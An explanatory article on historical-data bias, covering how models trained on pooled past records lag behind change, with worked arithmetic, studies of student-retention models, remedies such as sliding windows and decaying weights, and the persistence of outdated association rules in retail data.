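# Historical-data bias: how models trained on past records make the present and future look like the past

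## What historical-data bias is and how it arises

Historical-data bias is error that arises because a model learned from records that describe the past better than the present in which people use the model. The records may all have been accurate when they were made. But they accumulate over years, and if the world changes late in that period, most of them predate the change. A model that learns from all of them tends to reproduce the older pattern.

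A model here is a mathematical rule, learned from records or text called training data, that turns facts about a case into a prediction. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe the usual procedure with an imaginary lender. The lender gathers, say, 1,000 past cases, each with some inputs (income, occupation, debts) and an outcome (whether the person repaid). It might train the model on 600 of them, use 100 to choose between versions and keep 300 for a final test. All 1,000 outcomes must lie in the past, because the lender can't record whether a loan was repaid until the borrower has had time to repay it. Some lag between the data and the present is therefore unavoidable, and whether it does harm depends on what has changed in the meantime.

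### Two meanings of "historical bias"

The shorter phrase "historical bias" has two meanings in writing about AI. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Historical bias in AI systems* (2020), it arises when training data "no longer accurately reflects the current reality". For Suresh and Guttag, computer scientists at MIT, it can arise "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", because the world behind the data has patterns that do harm when a model repeats them. An earlier version of their work, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), classes this as a normative concern, a matter of how the world ought to be, and uses image search as the example. Women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and better data would not settle whether a search for "CEO" should return pictures in that proportion.

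Suresh and Guttag classify outdated data separately, as a form of representation bias, in which the sample does not match the people the model is later used on. They note that data that represented Boston 30 years ago will probably not represent the city today.

Other sources define the terms differently. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) uses "historical bias" for data produced by biased human decisions and "temporal bias" for problems caused by changes in behaviour over time. Its example of temporal bias is Washington State, where reoffending rates changed noticeably after the Offender Accountability Act introduced a new tool for predicting them. The tool had been trained on earlier records, which were a poor guide to later reoffending. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) uses "historical bias" for existing social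 inequalities that are reflected in data. One of its examples shows how easily the meanings overlap: men have historically held certain jobs, so a model might learn that men suit those jobs best. If men still hold nearly all of those jobs, the data is current and the objection is to the inequality itself, but if they no longer do, the data is also out of date.

Historical-data bias is the kind of error the Commission describes, and it is close to what Barr and colleagues call temporal bias. It can occur without any injustice, as when a route planner keeps recommending a bus line that closed last spring. It overlaps with the other meaning of the term when an injustice has shrunk but its records remain. Those records describe the unfair past accurately but are a poor guide to the present.

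*Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2020), the technical paper behind the Commission's definition, separates the two by simulation. An imaginary electricity company offers competitive contracts to people whom a model predicts to be profitable customers. In one scenario, women had looked less profitable than men in the past, but the gap had since narrowed. A model trained on the old records selected suitable women, meaning those who would in fact have been profitable, 13% less often than suitable men. Removing sex from the data only reduced the difference to 8%, because browsing history partly revealed a person's sex. Retraining on current records eliminated the difference and raised accuracy for women from 88% to 93%, the same as for men, so the company had been losing good customers as well as treating women badly.

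In another scenario, the data were accurate and current, and there was a real difference in average income between Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and other Australians. The model selected Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people 25% less often, and newer records would not have changed this. The researchers built these conditions into synthetic data, so the percentages don't show how large the effect is in real companies. The scenarios do suggest a practical test for whether an error comes from the data's age. If newer data of the same kind would correct the error, age was the cause, provided that the newer records are not themselves the product of earlier biased decisions.

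### Averaging, and choosing the majority

How old records outweigh new ones is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that in year t a source yields n_t records, and that a share p_t of them has some property. The pooled estimate is the share computed from all years together:

p = Σ(n_t × p_t) / Σ n_t

Each year counts by its number of records, and how recent the year is makes no difference.

A profession might leave 1,000 records a year for 20 years, 10% of them about women, and then 2,000 a year for two years, 60% of them about women. The first period contributes 20,000 records, including 2,000 about women, and the second contributes 4,000, including 2,400 about women. In the pooled data, 4,400 of 24,000 records, or 18.3%, are about women. That is well above the old share but less than a third of the present one.

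Ordinary training leads a model to the same number. As Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, set out, training searches among the available rules for the one with the smallest total error over all the records. The commonest measure of that error is

L(f) = Σ(f(x_i) − y_i)²

where x_i stands for the inputs of record i, y_i for its outcome and f(x_i) for the model's prediction. Code a woman as 1 and a man as 0, and give the model nothing but the name of the profession, so that it must use a single number f for every record. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where 2Σ(f − y_i) = 0. With N records this gives f = Σy_i / N, the plain average, which in the example is 18.3%. Typical learning algorithms place equal weight on every record by default, and Lattimore and colleagues draw the consequence that a model can perform well overall without performing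 well on a small group. In the profession the small group is the last two years.

A separate effect arises when the model has to give one answer instead of a share. Many models compute a probability for each possible answer and then, as Hellström and colleagues note, output the most probable one. With 18.3% for "woman" and 81.7% for "man", the output is "man" every time, which is wrong for 60% of the current records. Averaging had already reduced the figure for women from 60% to 18.3%, and choosing the most probable answer reduces it to zero.

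Choosing the majority is a separate problem from averaging, because it distorts results even where nothing has changed. In a profession that has always been 40% women, a model forced to give one answer would also output "man" every time. The US standards institute NIST uses the term "amplification bias" for outputs that are skewed compared with the distribution of the thing predicted. Averaging distorts results even without a forced choice. A program that drew its answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities, would output "woman" 18.3% of the time, which is still far from 60%.

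Together, these effects make an error very slow to correct. If the profession kept producing 2,000 records a year, 60% of them about women, women's share of all the records would not reach one half until 40 years after the change. Until then, the model's single answer would stay "man", even with regular retraining on the growing set of records.

### Language models

Text accumulates the way records do. A language model learns to predict text, and chatbots and coding assistants are built on such models. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns from a large body of text to predict each piece of a passage from what comes before it. Post-training is the later, shorter stage that shapes how the model answers. The training cutoff is the date at which the model's training data ends.

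Historical-data bias concerns facts that changed before the training cutoff. The training data contains the new version of such a fact, but may contain the old version many more times. This problem is less obvious than that of a fact that changed after the cutoff, whose new version is missing from the data. The profession example oversimplifies the effect, because a language model's prediction depends on the whole passage in front of it, not on one label. A date or version number in the question can shift the probabilities towards newer text. Without such a clue, the language model is closer to the position of the model that was given only the name of the profession.

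### When old records do no harm

If p_t is the same in every year, the pooled estimate equals p_t however many records each year has, and 20 extra years of data only make the estimate steadier. So whether old records bias the estimate depends on what has changed since they were made, not on their age itself. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of change, writing X for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

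Covariate shift is a change over time in how common the different inputs are, P(X), while their relation to the outcome stays the same. Think of a café that predicts from the weather whether a customer will want an iced drink. An unusually hot summer brings more hot days, but on a hot day the same share of customers as before asks for ice, and a rule learned in cooler years still works. Concept shift is a change in the relation itself, P(Y|X). The café meets it when iced coffee comes into fashion and people start to order it on cold days too. The weather is as it was, the right prediction is different, and years of old receipts now count against it. The change in the profession is a concept shift, since the same input, the profession's name, now goes with a different outcome. (Usage varies here as well. "Concept drift" is commonly a synonym for concept shift, but NIST defines it as the use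 of a system outside its planned domain.)

Covariate shift can still cause errors if the inputs that have become common were rare in the training data. Lattimore and colleagues also simulated this, using an electricity company that had always sold to older people and then started targeting younger ones. People under 25 made up less than 1% of its 10,000 training records. The model was 94% accurate on the training data but 87% accurate for the younger applicants. Adding 900 records of young people raised accuracy for that group to 90%. The company had too few records of young people, whose behaviour had not changed, so the remedy was to collect more records and keep the old ones.

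Even under concept shift, a model can avoid the error if the records carry dates and the model can use them. With the year as an input, a sufficiently flexible model can learn that the share of women was 10% for 20 years and 60% afterwards, and will give 60% for the latest year. A less flexible model, which can only fit a straight line to the same 24,000 records, puts the share in the latest year at about 35%, because the 20 years at 10% lower the line. This is better than 18.3%, but it is below half, so the model's single answer would still be "man".

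### Dropping the old records

A blunter remedy is to shorten the training window, the period from which the training records are drawn. In the profession, a two-year window gives the right figure, 60%. The window has to be about that short, because a four-year window gives 43.3% and the same single answer as before.

Training a system only on recent data can reduce historical-data bias but introduce other errors. The Australian Human Rights Commission's interactive graphic, *effect of historical disadvantage on algorithmic selections*, illustrates this with a fictional lender whose system uses past data to accept or reject loan applications. The inequality between men and women in that data was large at first and has been shrinking. A system that learns from the whole period from 2015 to 2020 therefore rejects too many suitable women. Restricting the data to 2019 and 2020 deals with that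 problem, but the system then makes new errors on both men and women because it has too few records to learn from.

The Australian Human Rights Commission gives a numerical version of the example, with 20 men and 20 women who are customers of a service instead of loan applicants. With income data from 2015, the system mistakenly rejects three women because of historical bias, and with data from 2017 it rejects two. With data from 2019, it rejects one man and one woman, this time for lack of training data. The Australian gender pay gap in total remuneration did fall, from 24.7% in 2014 to 20.8% in 2019, but the rejections are invented, so they can illustrate the trade-off but not measure it. In the example, moving from 2017 to 2019 data makes the system fairer, because women no longer bear all the mistaken rejections, but no more accurate, because there are still two.

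Lattimore and colleagues also note that, although retraining on current data worked well in their simulation, discarding old records in practice often leaves too little data to learn from. As an alternative, they mention modelling the change over time, which means keeping the old records and adjusting the system's decisions for the trend. This requires someone to know how the relation has been changing or estimate it from the data, and a few recent records may provide little evidence for that as well.

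## Predicting which students stay: what happens when older records are added

The lender in the Australian example had to choose between old records that misled its system and too few new ones, but its applicants were fictional. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the same choice with real data in *When the Past Misleads*. They trained models to predict which college students would return for a second year, and added older and older records to see whether the predictions improved. They also ran a simulation in which they could control what changed over time.

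Both parts of the study measure accuracy by AUC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The model gives each student a score, higher for those it expects to return, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen returner has a higher score than a randomly chosen leaver. If three students in a class returned and two left, there are six pairs of one returner and one leaver. If the returner has the higher score in five of those pairs, AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of returners correctly labelled as returners against the share of leavers wrongly labelled as returners, for every possible cut-off score. Yao and colleagues chose AUC because it needs no fixed cut-off, and a sensible cut-off for one year might not suit another.

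AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every student's chance of returning fell by ten points, a model trained on old records would overstate everyone's chances but still rank the students correctly, so AUC would barely change. The results below therefore show whether old records make the ranking worse, but an error in the overall level, like the 18.3% in the profession example, could go undetected.

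### The simulation

The simulated history has 50 periods of 5,000 records, each with 19 inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. A logistic rule produces the outcomes by multiplying each input by a coefficient, adding up the results and converting the sum into a probability. Yao and colleagues always tested on the most recent period. They trained a model of the same form as the rule, logistic regression, first on the period just before the test period and then on more and more of the earlier ones.

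When nothing changed over time, adding older records helped slightly at first and then not at all. Under covariate shift, where the typical inputs drifted but the coefficients stayed fixed, AUC stayed level however far back the window reached. Under concept shift, where the coefficients moved gradually from one set of values to another, AUC held steady for a while and then fell continuously as the window grew. When both shifts occurred, AUC also fell, but by less.

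The simulation's design partly explains why covariate shift was harmless. Because the model had the same form as the rule that generated the data, training could recover the right coefficients from almost any mix of inputs. A model of the wrong form fits best where its records are most numerous, so a change in the mix can affect its accuracy. The design also partly explains the early plateau, since 5,000 records are plenty for estimating 19 coefficients.

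### Twelve years of student records

The field study covers 1,307,789 students who first entered one of 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. Community colleges are public institutions with two-year programmes, and they usually lose a larger share of their students than universities do. The models predicted whether a student would enrol at the same college again the following autumn. For each college, the training window ended in 2020 and started in successively earlier years, back to 2010. The test used students who entered in 2021. On average, each college had about 4,700 new students a year, close to the simulation's 5,000 records per period.

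As the window grew, the colleges followed three patterns. In some, AUC stayed roughly flat. In others, it improved slowly but steadily, so even the oldest records were of some use. In the rest, it rose at first and then declined. Every college could add at least a little history without lowering its AUC.

To connect these patterns with the two shifts, the researchers had to measure concept shift without knowing the true rule. They estimated each student's chance of returning from the outcomes of the most similar students, once for the training years and once for 2021, and scored how much the estimates differed. Because a change in the student population also affects who counts as similar, they removed the part of the score that covariate shift could predict.

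Across the full sample, neither covariate shift nor concept shift had a statistically significant effect on AUC. Yao and colleagues then divided the training sets into thirds by size. In the third with the largest training sets, more concept shift was associated with lower AUC (β = −0.5412, p = .003). This slope means that, when there is no covariate shift, AUC is about 0.005 lower for each 0.01 increase in the concept shift score. Yao and colleagues suggest that the harm is hard to see in models trained on fewer records because their performance varies so much by chance.

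That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers made the split after the null result. Each college's windows are far from independent observations, because every longer window contains all the shorter ones and they share one test year. Within a college, the largest training sets also include the oldest records, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of age. The test year, 2021, also fell during the pandemic.

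Yao and colleagues' interpretation of one regression result as compounded harm is also doubtful. In the larger training sets, the regression's term for the two shifts occurring together was positive. Because the regression predicts AUC, a positive term means that the two shifts together lower AUC less than expected from their separate effects. This fits the milder decline in the simulation with both shifts.

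Other research also suggests that student records go out of date. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) evaluates five models that use a student's past answers to predict whether the next one will be correct. AUC fell for all five as the number of years between the training data and the evaluation data grew. This doesn't settle whether a college should add old records to recent ones, because the models in that comparison weren't trained on any recent records.

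### Groups that change at different speeds

When the relation between inputs and outcome changes faster for one group of students than for another, a single model for all students has to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other. Yao and colleagues simulated this by changing that relation for one group (a concept shift) and keeping it fixed for the other. As the training window grew, AUC fell for the changing group and rose slightly for the stable one, because the older records moved the model's coefficients closer to the relation that held for the stable group. When only the distribution of one group's inputs changed (a covariate shift), the difference in AUC between the groups stayed roughly constant.

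They also simulated people who belong to two changing groups at once, as a woman from an ethnic minority might. The disparity could shrink if the two groups' relations changed in the same direction, and grow if they changed in opposite directions. Checking each group separately would not have revealed this.

For the real colleges, the researchers compared four groups of students, defined by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority (Black, Hispanic or American Indian). The more the groups differed in concept shift, the wider the gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served group (β = 0.5558, p = .002). Differences in covariate shift had no detectable effect (p = .916). No group was consistently worst off across the colleges, so a college could not use the others' results to tell which of its own students an old data set would harm.

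### How many years to keep

Yao and colleagues could not identify the point at which another year of records stops helping. A short calculation shows what that point depends on. Suppose a single rate, such as the share of students who return, rises by d every year. Each year supplies n records with variance s², and the average of the latest k years is used to estimate the latest year's rate.

The true rate j years before the latest was lower by jd. Averaged over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1, the shortfall is d(k − 1)/2. This is the error from drift, and more records per year do nothing to reduce it. The average also misses by chance, since it rests on only nk records, and the variance of such an average is s²/(nk). The expected squared error is the square of the first error plus this variance:

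E(k) = d²(k − 1)²/4 + s²/(nk)

For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near one half, s² is about 0.25. If the rate rises by two percentage points a year (d = 0.02), the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Years averaged (k) | 100 records a year | 10,000 records a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00250 | 0.000025 |
| 2 | 0.00135 | 0.000113 |
| 3 | 0.00123 | 0.000408 |
| 4 | 0.00153 | 0.000906 |
| 11 | 0.01023 | 0.010002 |

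The best window is three years when there are 100 records a year, but only one year when there are 10,000. An estimate from a single year of 100 records is typically off by five points through chance alone, so steadying it with two more years of records is worth the two points of drift error they add. With 10,000 records, the chance error is only half a point. Adding a second year would remove only part of that and add a full point of drift error. At eleven years, the longest window in the college study, both estimates are off by about ten points, and the hundredfold difference in records hardly matters.

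Large data sets therefore need less history, because they have little chance error for old records to remove. Setting the slope of E(k) to zero gives the equation for the best window, k²(k − 1) = 2s²/(nd²). When the best window is long, its length is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of n, so having eight times as many records a year roughly halves it. In the example, one year is enough once n exceeds 1,250.

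By that figure, a college with 4,700 new students a year should use one year of records, yet some of the colleges gained from a decade. Their relations may have changed more slowly than two points a year. A retention model also needs more records because it has to estimate many quantities rather than one rate. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a general version of the trade-off that accounts for this complexity. If ν measures the complexity of the rules a model can choose from and Δ is the largest change from one record to the next, the best number of recent records is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), so a more complex model should be trained on records from further back.

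Δ is usually unknown, and Mazzetto and Upfal's main result is an algorithm that chooses the window without it. The algorithm compares the latest r records with the latest 2r. If the two samples differ by no more than chance could explain, it doubles the window and compares again; otherwise it stops. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee.

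However, old records can be worth keeping even when they differ from new ones. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) analyses a case where outcomes become more or less noisy over time but the best prediction for each input stays the same. Old records then add no bias, but a discrepancy measure, the type of comparison Mazzetto and Upfal use, can still detect the change in noise and lead to a needlessly short window.

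### Sliding windows

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which keeps the latest k years and drops the oldest year when a new one arrives. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) compared this with retraining on the full history for models that predict disk and job failures in data centres. The sliding window used up to 25% less energy, and earlier research had found that both approaches maintain accuracy. But the three data sets span only 29 days to 12 months, so they had much less time to go out of date than the college records.

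After an abrupt change, the right window length depends on how long ago the change happened. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) includes a test of windows of 100 to 2,000 records on a model that detects unusual data. After the change, the model with the smallest window adapted fastest, but the one with the largest window ended up more accurate. To address this, the researchers ran several models together, with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 records.

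Small groups lose the most accuracy from a short window. Suppose a college system has 10,000 new students a year, 100 of them from one minority, and the rate drifts by two points a year for everyone. According to the table, the best window is then one year for the students as a whole and three for the minority. If everyone gets a one-year window, the estimate of the minority's rate is typically off by 5 points instead of 3.5. If everyone gets a three-year window, the error for the whole student body rises from half a point to two points. Using a different window for each group would avoid this tradeoff, but it requires a separate estimate for each group.

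A sliding window also discards patterns that may come back. If a college has dropped its records from the last recession, its model will have no recession data to learn from when the next one changes which students stay.

### Weights that decay with age

Weighting by age keeps all the records but makes older ones count for less. A common scheme multiplies a record's weight by a fixed factor for each year of age, and its half-life is the time in which the weight halves. In the example with 100 records a year and a long history, a half-life of one year gives an expected squared error of 0.00123, the same as the three-year window, because the average age of the data is one year in both cases and the chance error is equal. Unlike the window, weighting never drops a record completely, so an old pattern keeps a small influence, though usually too small to produce the right prediction straight away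 if the pattern returns.

In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) estimated from data how much weight to give records of different ages. They show mathematically that equal weights are best when error comes mostly from chance, and that concentrating weight on recent data can be best when it comes mostly from change over time. In a test predicting the next day's volatility for 15 stock market indices, their weights beat both equal weighting and training on the latest ten weeks alone, but did no better than ordinary decaying weights. They also used age weights to retrain the final stage of models that predict gender from American yearbook photographs. The models were trained on photographs taken before 1970 and tested on later ones. Average accuracy rose for ten of eleven training methods, including from 80.9% to 84.0%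 with standard training.

These gains depend on the change being lasting, as *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) demonstrates. Baranovski used age weights to choose between models, not to train them. Each candidate model predicted from a single characteristic, and its score was a weighted average of its accuracy in past periods. In US earnings data from 1975 to 2025, the best single predictor of hourly pay was sex until 1982 and education from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers a year, equal weights took until 1990 to catch up with this change, and weights with a five-year half-life took until 1988. Using only the latest year was fastest, but with 100 or fewer workers a year, its excess error was three to four times that of the half-life weights, because one small sample could not rank the predictors reliably.

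Flight delays from 2010 to 2025 gave the opposite result. The hour of departure was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months, and when another predictor did better, it usually did so for only a month or two. With 250 or more flights a month, equal weights were best and the latest month alone was worst, because it often reflected a pattern that was about to disappear. Baranovski also tried giving more weight to past records from the same calendar month, in case the patterns were seasonal, but this did no better than equal weights. The half-life weights were never the worst of the three methods on either data set. They are a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know whether a change will last, though at 250 flights a month their excess error was 2.4 times that of the best decay rate in hindsight.

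### Anticipating the trend

Windows and weights can only reduce the influence of the past, so they still lag behind a steady trend. Lattimore and colleagues mention a more ambitious remedy, which is to estimate the trend and correct for it. In the example with 100 records a year, a straight line fitted to twelve years of data estimates the latest rate with an expected squared error of 0.00074, well below the 0.00123 of the best window. But if the rate has been level for the last four years, the line overshoots by 2.8 points and its error doubles to 0.0015, while a three-year average has an error of only 0.0008. The line also does poorly with a short history. Fitted to three years of steady drift, it has an error of 0.0021, which is worse than averaging the three years. A small group with few recent records may provide no better basis for estimating a trend than this three-year history.

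In *ABCinML*, Almuzaini, Pennock and Bhatt (2022) applied anticipation to fairness between groups. Their method forecasts how common each combination of group and outcome will be in the next period. It then uses a mix of current and forecast proportions to reweight the training records so that group and outcome are less closely linked. They compared it with a model that was also retrained each period and used the same kind of weights, but based them on current proportions only. Adding the forecast reduced the difference between groups in how often the model gave a positive prediction, from 0.071 to 0.064 for school funding requests, from 0.043 to 0.027 for online comments and from 0.074 to 0.058 for incomes in California. AUC hardly changed.

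The improvement did not extend to every measure. For the online comments, the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments correctly identified widened from 0.044 to 0.054. The researchers also chose the mix of forecast and current proportions that gave the best result on their main measure, and the best mix varied widely. The forecast alone worked best for the comments, but for the funding requests it left a larger difference between groups than the current proportions alone did. The forecast was an average of the last few periods. Under a steady trend, such an average is further from the next period's value than the latest value is. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from smoothing out chance variation rather than from anticipating change.

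Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried projecting larger models forward in time. They saved a version of a model after each period of training, measured how its internal numbers had changed since the previous version, and continued the change in the same direction. They tested this method, and several ways of combining old versions, on news, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photographs. No method consistently beat using the latest version. In one test on news summaries, they used future data to choose how far to continue the change. The best step was often smaller than the last observed change, and sometimes it was in the opposite direction.

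LoTiC, a newer method that also models change over time, did better. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026), it ranks first in nine of ten settings from four real-world benchmarks. One of these benchmarks is the yearbook collection that Madaan and colleagues used, so easier data probably doesn't fully explain the better results. Their negative result applies most directly to simple projections from saved versions of a model. Their more general objection, that past data cannot show that a trend will continue, also applies to LoTiC. Any method of this kind depends on an assumption about how the world will change.

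## Shopping records: how association rules keep old patterns and miss new ones

Retailers use association rules to find out what customers buy together. A rule has the form "transactions containing A tend also to contain B". Rules are found by counting transactions, and a rule goes on the retailer's list only if the counts reach certain minimums. Old records can therefore keep an outdated rule on the list or keep a new one off it, whereas in the college models they could shift a student's score by a little or a lot.

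### Support, confidence and lift

Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, set out the method at IBM, at a time when bar codes had begun to give shops a record of every purchase. A transaction is the set of items that a customer buys in one visit. Two figures describe a rule A → B:

support = (transactions with both A and B) / (all transactions)

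confidence = (transactions with both A and B) / (transactions with A)

Confidence measures how strong the link is. Support measures how much evidence there is for the link and whether it is common enough to matter to the business. The user chooses a minimum for each, and the program returns every rule that meets both.

Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 46,873 transactions from a large retailer, each recording which of 63 departments a customer had bought from. They kept only rules with at least 1% support and 50% confidence. Of the customers who bought tyres, 98.8% also bought automotive services, and 5.79% of all transactions included both. The rule leading from home laundry appliances to maintenance agreements had a confidence of 66.55%, but its support was only 1.25%, so it would have missed the 1% cutoff if a quarter fewer transactions had included both.

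Many analysts add a third measure, lift, which is the confidence divided by the share of all transactions that contain B. A lift of 1 means that customers who buy A are no more likely than others to buy B. In *Temporal Association Rule Mining*, Segura-Delgado, Gacto and colleagues (2020) explain that confidence alone can mislead because it ignores how common B is. If 90% of customers buy milk, almost any product will seem to predict milk.

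None of the three formulas uses the transaction date, although sales records typically include it along with the items (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994, *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*). Confidence is therefore an average of the yearly confidence values, weighted by each year's number of transactions containing A.

### The Apriori algorithm

A shop with 1,000 products has 2^1000 possible sets of products, far too many to count. Agrawal and Srikant's algorithm, Apriori, avoids most of them because a set of items can't be more common than any of its parts. If fewer than 1% of customers buy dill, fewer than 1% buy dill with cheese. The purchases below follow their worked example, with groceries in place of numbered items.

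| Transaction | Items |
|---|---|
| 1 | apples, cheese, dill |
| 2 | bread, cheese, eggs |
| 3 | apples, bread, cheese, eggs |
| 4 | bread, eggs |

With a minimum support of two transactions, Apriori proceeds as follows.

1. It counts single items. Bread, cheese and eggs appear three times each, apples twice and dill once, so it discards dill.
2. It forms all six pairs of the remaining items and counts them. Bread and eggs appear together three times. Apples and cheese, bread and cheese, and cheese and eggs appear together twice. It discards the other two pairs, which appear once each.
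3. It joins pairs that have the same first item in alphabetical order. Bread–cheese and bread–eggs give bread–cheese–eggs. Before counting this set, it checks that every pair inside it has passed. Cheese–eggs has, so it counts the set and finds it twice.
4. It stops, because one set of three has nothing to join with.

The program then splits the surviving sets into rules. Both customers who bought bread and cheese also bought eggs, so the rule bread and cheese → eggs has 100% confidence. The rule cheese → bread has 67% confidence, which would pass a 50% minimum. But three of the four customers bought bread, so the lift is 0.67/0.75, or 0.89, which means cheese buyers were slightly less likely to buy bread than customers overall.

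### An outdated rule that stays on the list

Suppose a shop has a million transactions, 900,000 old and 100,000 recent, and requires 1% support and 70% confidence. Product A is in 10% of the transactions in both periods. In the old period, 80% of the customers who bought A also bought B, but in the recent one only 20% did. The confidence of A → B over the whole database is

(72,000 + 2,000) / (90,000 + 10,000) = 74%

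so the rule passes. Its support, 7.4%, is also well above the minimum. Lift gives no warning either. If 20% of all customers buy B in both periods, the recent lift is exactly 1, which means that A and B now have nothing to do with each other. The pooled lift is 3.7.

If recent transactions are a share r of the total, the pooled confidence is (80 − 60r)%. It falls below the 70% minimum only when r exceeds one sixth. With 900,000 old transactions, that requires more than 180,000 recent ones. At 100,000 transactions a year, the rule would stay on the list for almost two years after it stopped being true. With the 50% minimum that Agrawal and colleagues used, it would stay on the list for nine years.

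This calculation assumes that A sells as well as before. Outdated rules last longest for products whose sales are falling. If A has dropped to 2% of recent transactions, each recent year adds only 2,000 transactions containing it, compared with 90,000 old ones. The recent ones need to exceed 18,000, which again takes nine years, even with the 70% minimum.

A stricter minimum removes outdated rules sooner but delays new ones. If the confidence of a rule about two old products had instead risen from 20% to 80%, the pooled confidence would not reach 70% until there were 4.5 million recent transactions, five sixths of the total.

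*Discovering Relationships Among Association Rules Over Time* (Chen, 2008) uses 23 invented purchases over three years to show how a pooled figure can hide the direction of change. Of the customers who bought toothbrush A, 100% also bought toothpaste C in the first year, 80% in the second and 60% in the third. For toothbrush B, the figures were 60%, 80% and 100%. When the three years are combined, both rules have the same confidence, 77% (10 of 13). A shop that wanted to sell more of the toothpaste and looked only at the pooled figure would have no reason to prefer either toothbrush, although by the third year B was clearly the better choice.

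### A new pair that never appears

Suppose the same shop introduced a product, N, at the start of the recent period. N is in 6% of recent transactions, and 5% contain both N and an older product, P. Of the 6,000 transactions that include N, 5,000 also include P, so N → P has a confidence of 83%. But 5,000 transactions are only 0.5% of a million, half the minimum support. N itself is in only 0.6% of all transactions, so Apriori discards it in the first pass and never counts the pair or any larger set that contains it.

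No old transaction contains N, so the rule's pooled confidence is still the correct 83%. The old records only increase the denominator of its support, but this lowers the support enough that the program never calculates the confidence.

The pair reaches 1% support once recent transactions are a fifth of the total, which takes 225,000 of them, or two years and three months. A pair in 2% of recent transactions would take nine years to reach it. Until then, the shop has no way of noticing the gap. It can check A → B against last month's sales because that rule is on the list, but N → P is missing, just as it would be if N and P were unrelated.

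Lowering the minimum support to 0.4% would let the pair pass, but it would also leave A → B on the list and admit every other set found in at least 4,000 of the million transactions, however old. Lee, Lin and Chen (2001), in *On Mining General Temporal Association Rules in a Publication Database*, reject this approach because the interesting new rules would be lost among many less important ones with higher support.

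### Counting only while a product is on sale

Another repair is to change the denominator. Ale and Rossi (2000), in *An approach to discovering temporal association rules*, observed that support is calculated as a share of all transactions, including those from a time when the product may not have existed. They count only the transactions within the items' lifespan. Kim and Ale, in *Descubrimiento Incremental de las Reglas de Asociación Temporales*, define an item's lifespan as the period from the first transaction that contains it to the last, and a set's lifespan as the period its items have in common. N and P have only the recent period in common, so their support is 5,000 of 100,000, or 5%, and the program finds the rule.

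An item that sold once would have a lifespan of one transaction and a support of 100%. To exclude such cases, the method also requires a minimum lifespan, set as a fraction of the time the database covers. Ale and Rossi call the length of an item's lifespan its "temporal support." The requirement brings back some of the delay, since a new product has to be on sale for the minimum time before any rule can include it.

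Measuring support over a product's lifetime also causes trouble when a shop discontinues the product. Later transactions no longer enter the denominator, so the support of the product's rules never falls. Zimbrão, de Souza and colleagues (2002) point out in *An Algorithm to Discover Calendar-based Temporal Association Rules with Item's Lifespan Restriction* that such rules tend to disappear by themselves under ordinary support. Ale and Rossi therefore use age as a sign of obsolescence. The user sets a date, and the program drops any item last sold before it. Dropping single items is enough because it also removes every larger set that contains them.

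None of this removes the rule A → B. Customers still buy both products, so neither is obsolete. Both were on sale throughout, so the rule's confidence is still 74%. Lifetimes account for changes in what the shop sells, but not for changes in which of the same products customers buy together.

Kim and Ale partly address such changes. If a set is too rare over its whole lifespan, their method searches for shorter intervals in which it is frequent enough. But it reports the longest interval that reaches the minimum support, which can dilute a new pattern. Suppose customers never used to buy two old products, X and Y, together, but 5% of recent transactions contain both. If the minimum support is 1%, the longest qualifying interval covers the latest 500,000 transactions, 400,000 of them from before the change. If X is in 10% of transactions throughout, the confidence of X → Y is 50% in the recent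 period but only 10% in that interval. The method therefore finds the pair but rejects the rule under any reasonable minimum confidence.

### A bookshop with new titles

Lee and colleagues applied a similar idea to products with known publication dates, such as books. Their example has 12 transactions from January to March 2001, with minimums of 30% support and 75% confidence. Ordinary mining finds only one rule, that customers who buy book C, published in 1997, also buy book B, published in 1996. Counting only transactions since the newest book in each set came out adds four rules, each involving one of two books published in February and March. In one of these, everyone who bought F, the March book, also bought B.

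The rule that everyone who buys F also buys B is based on only three customers. B is in 8 of the 12 transactions, so even if F's buyers had no special interest in B, all three would buy it about 30% of the time, (2/3)³. Using a shorter period also reduces the number of purchases a rule needs. A minimum support of 30% requires four transactions in the whole database, but only two in March. A shop with 100,000 recent transactions would still have enough data, while a small shop may miss fewer real rules but find more accidental ones.

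Counting over different periods also breaks Apriori's shortcut, because an item that is too rare over its own lifetime can be part of a set that is common over a shorter one. Suppose P was in 0.5% of old transactions and is in 5% of recent ones. Its lifetime support is 0.95%, so Apriori would discard it. But every recent transaction with P may also include N, which would give the pair a support of 5% since N's launch.

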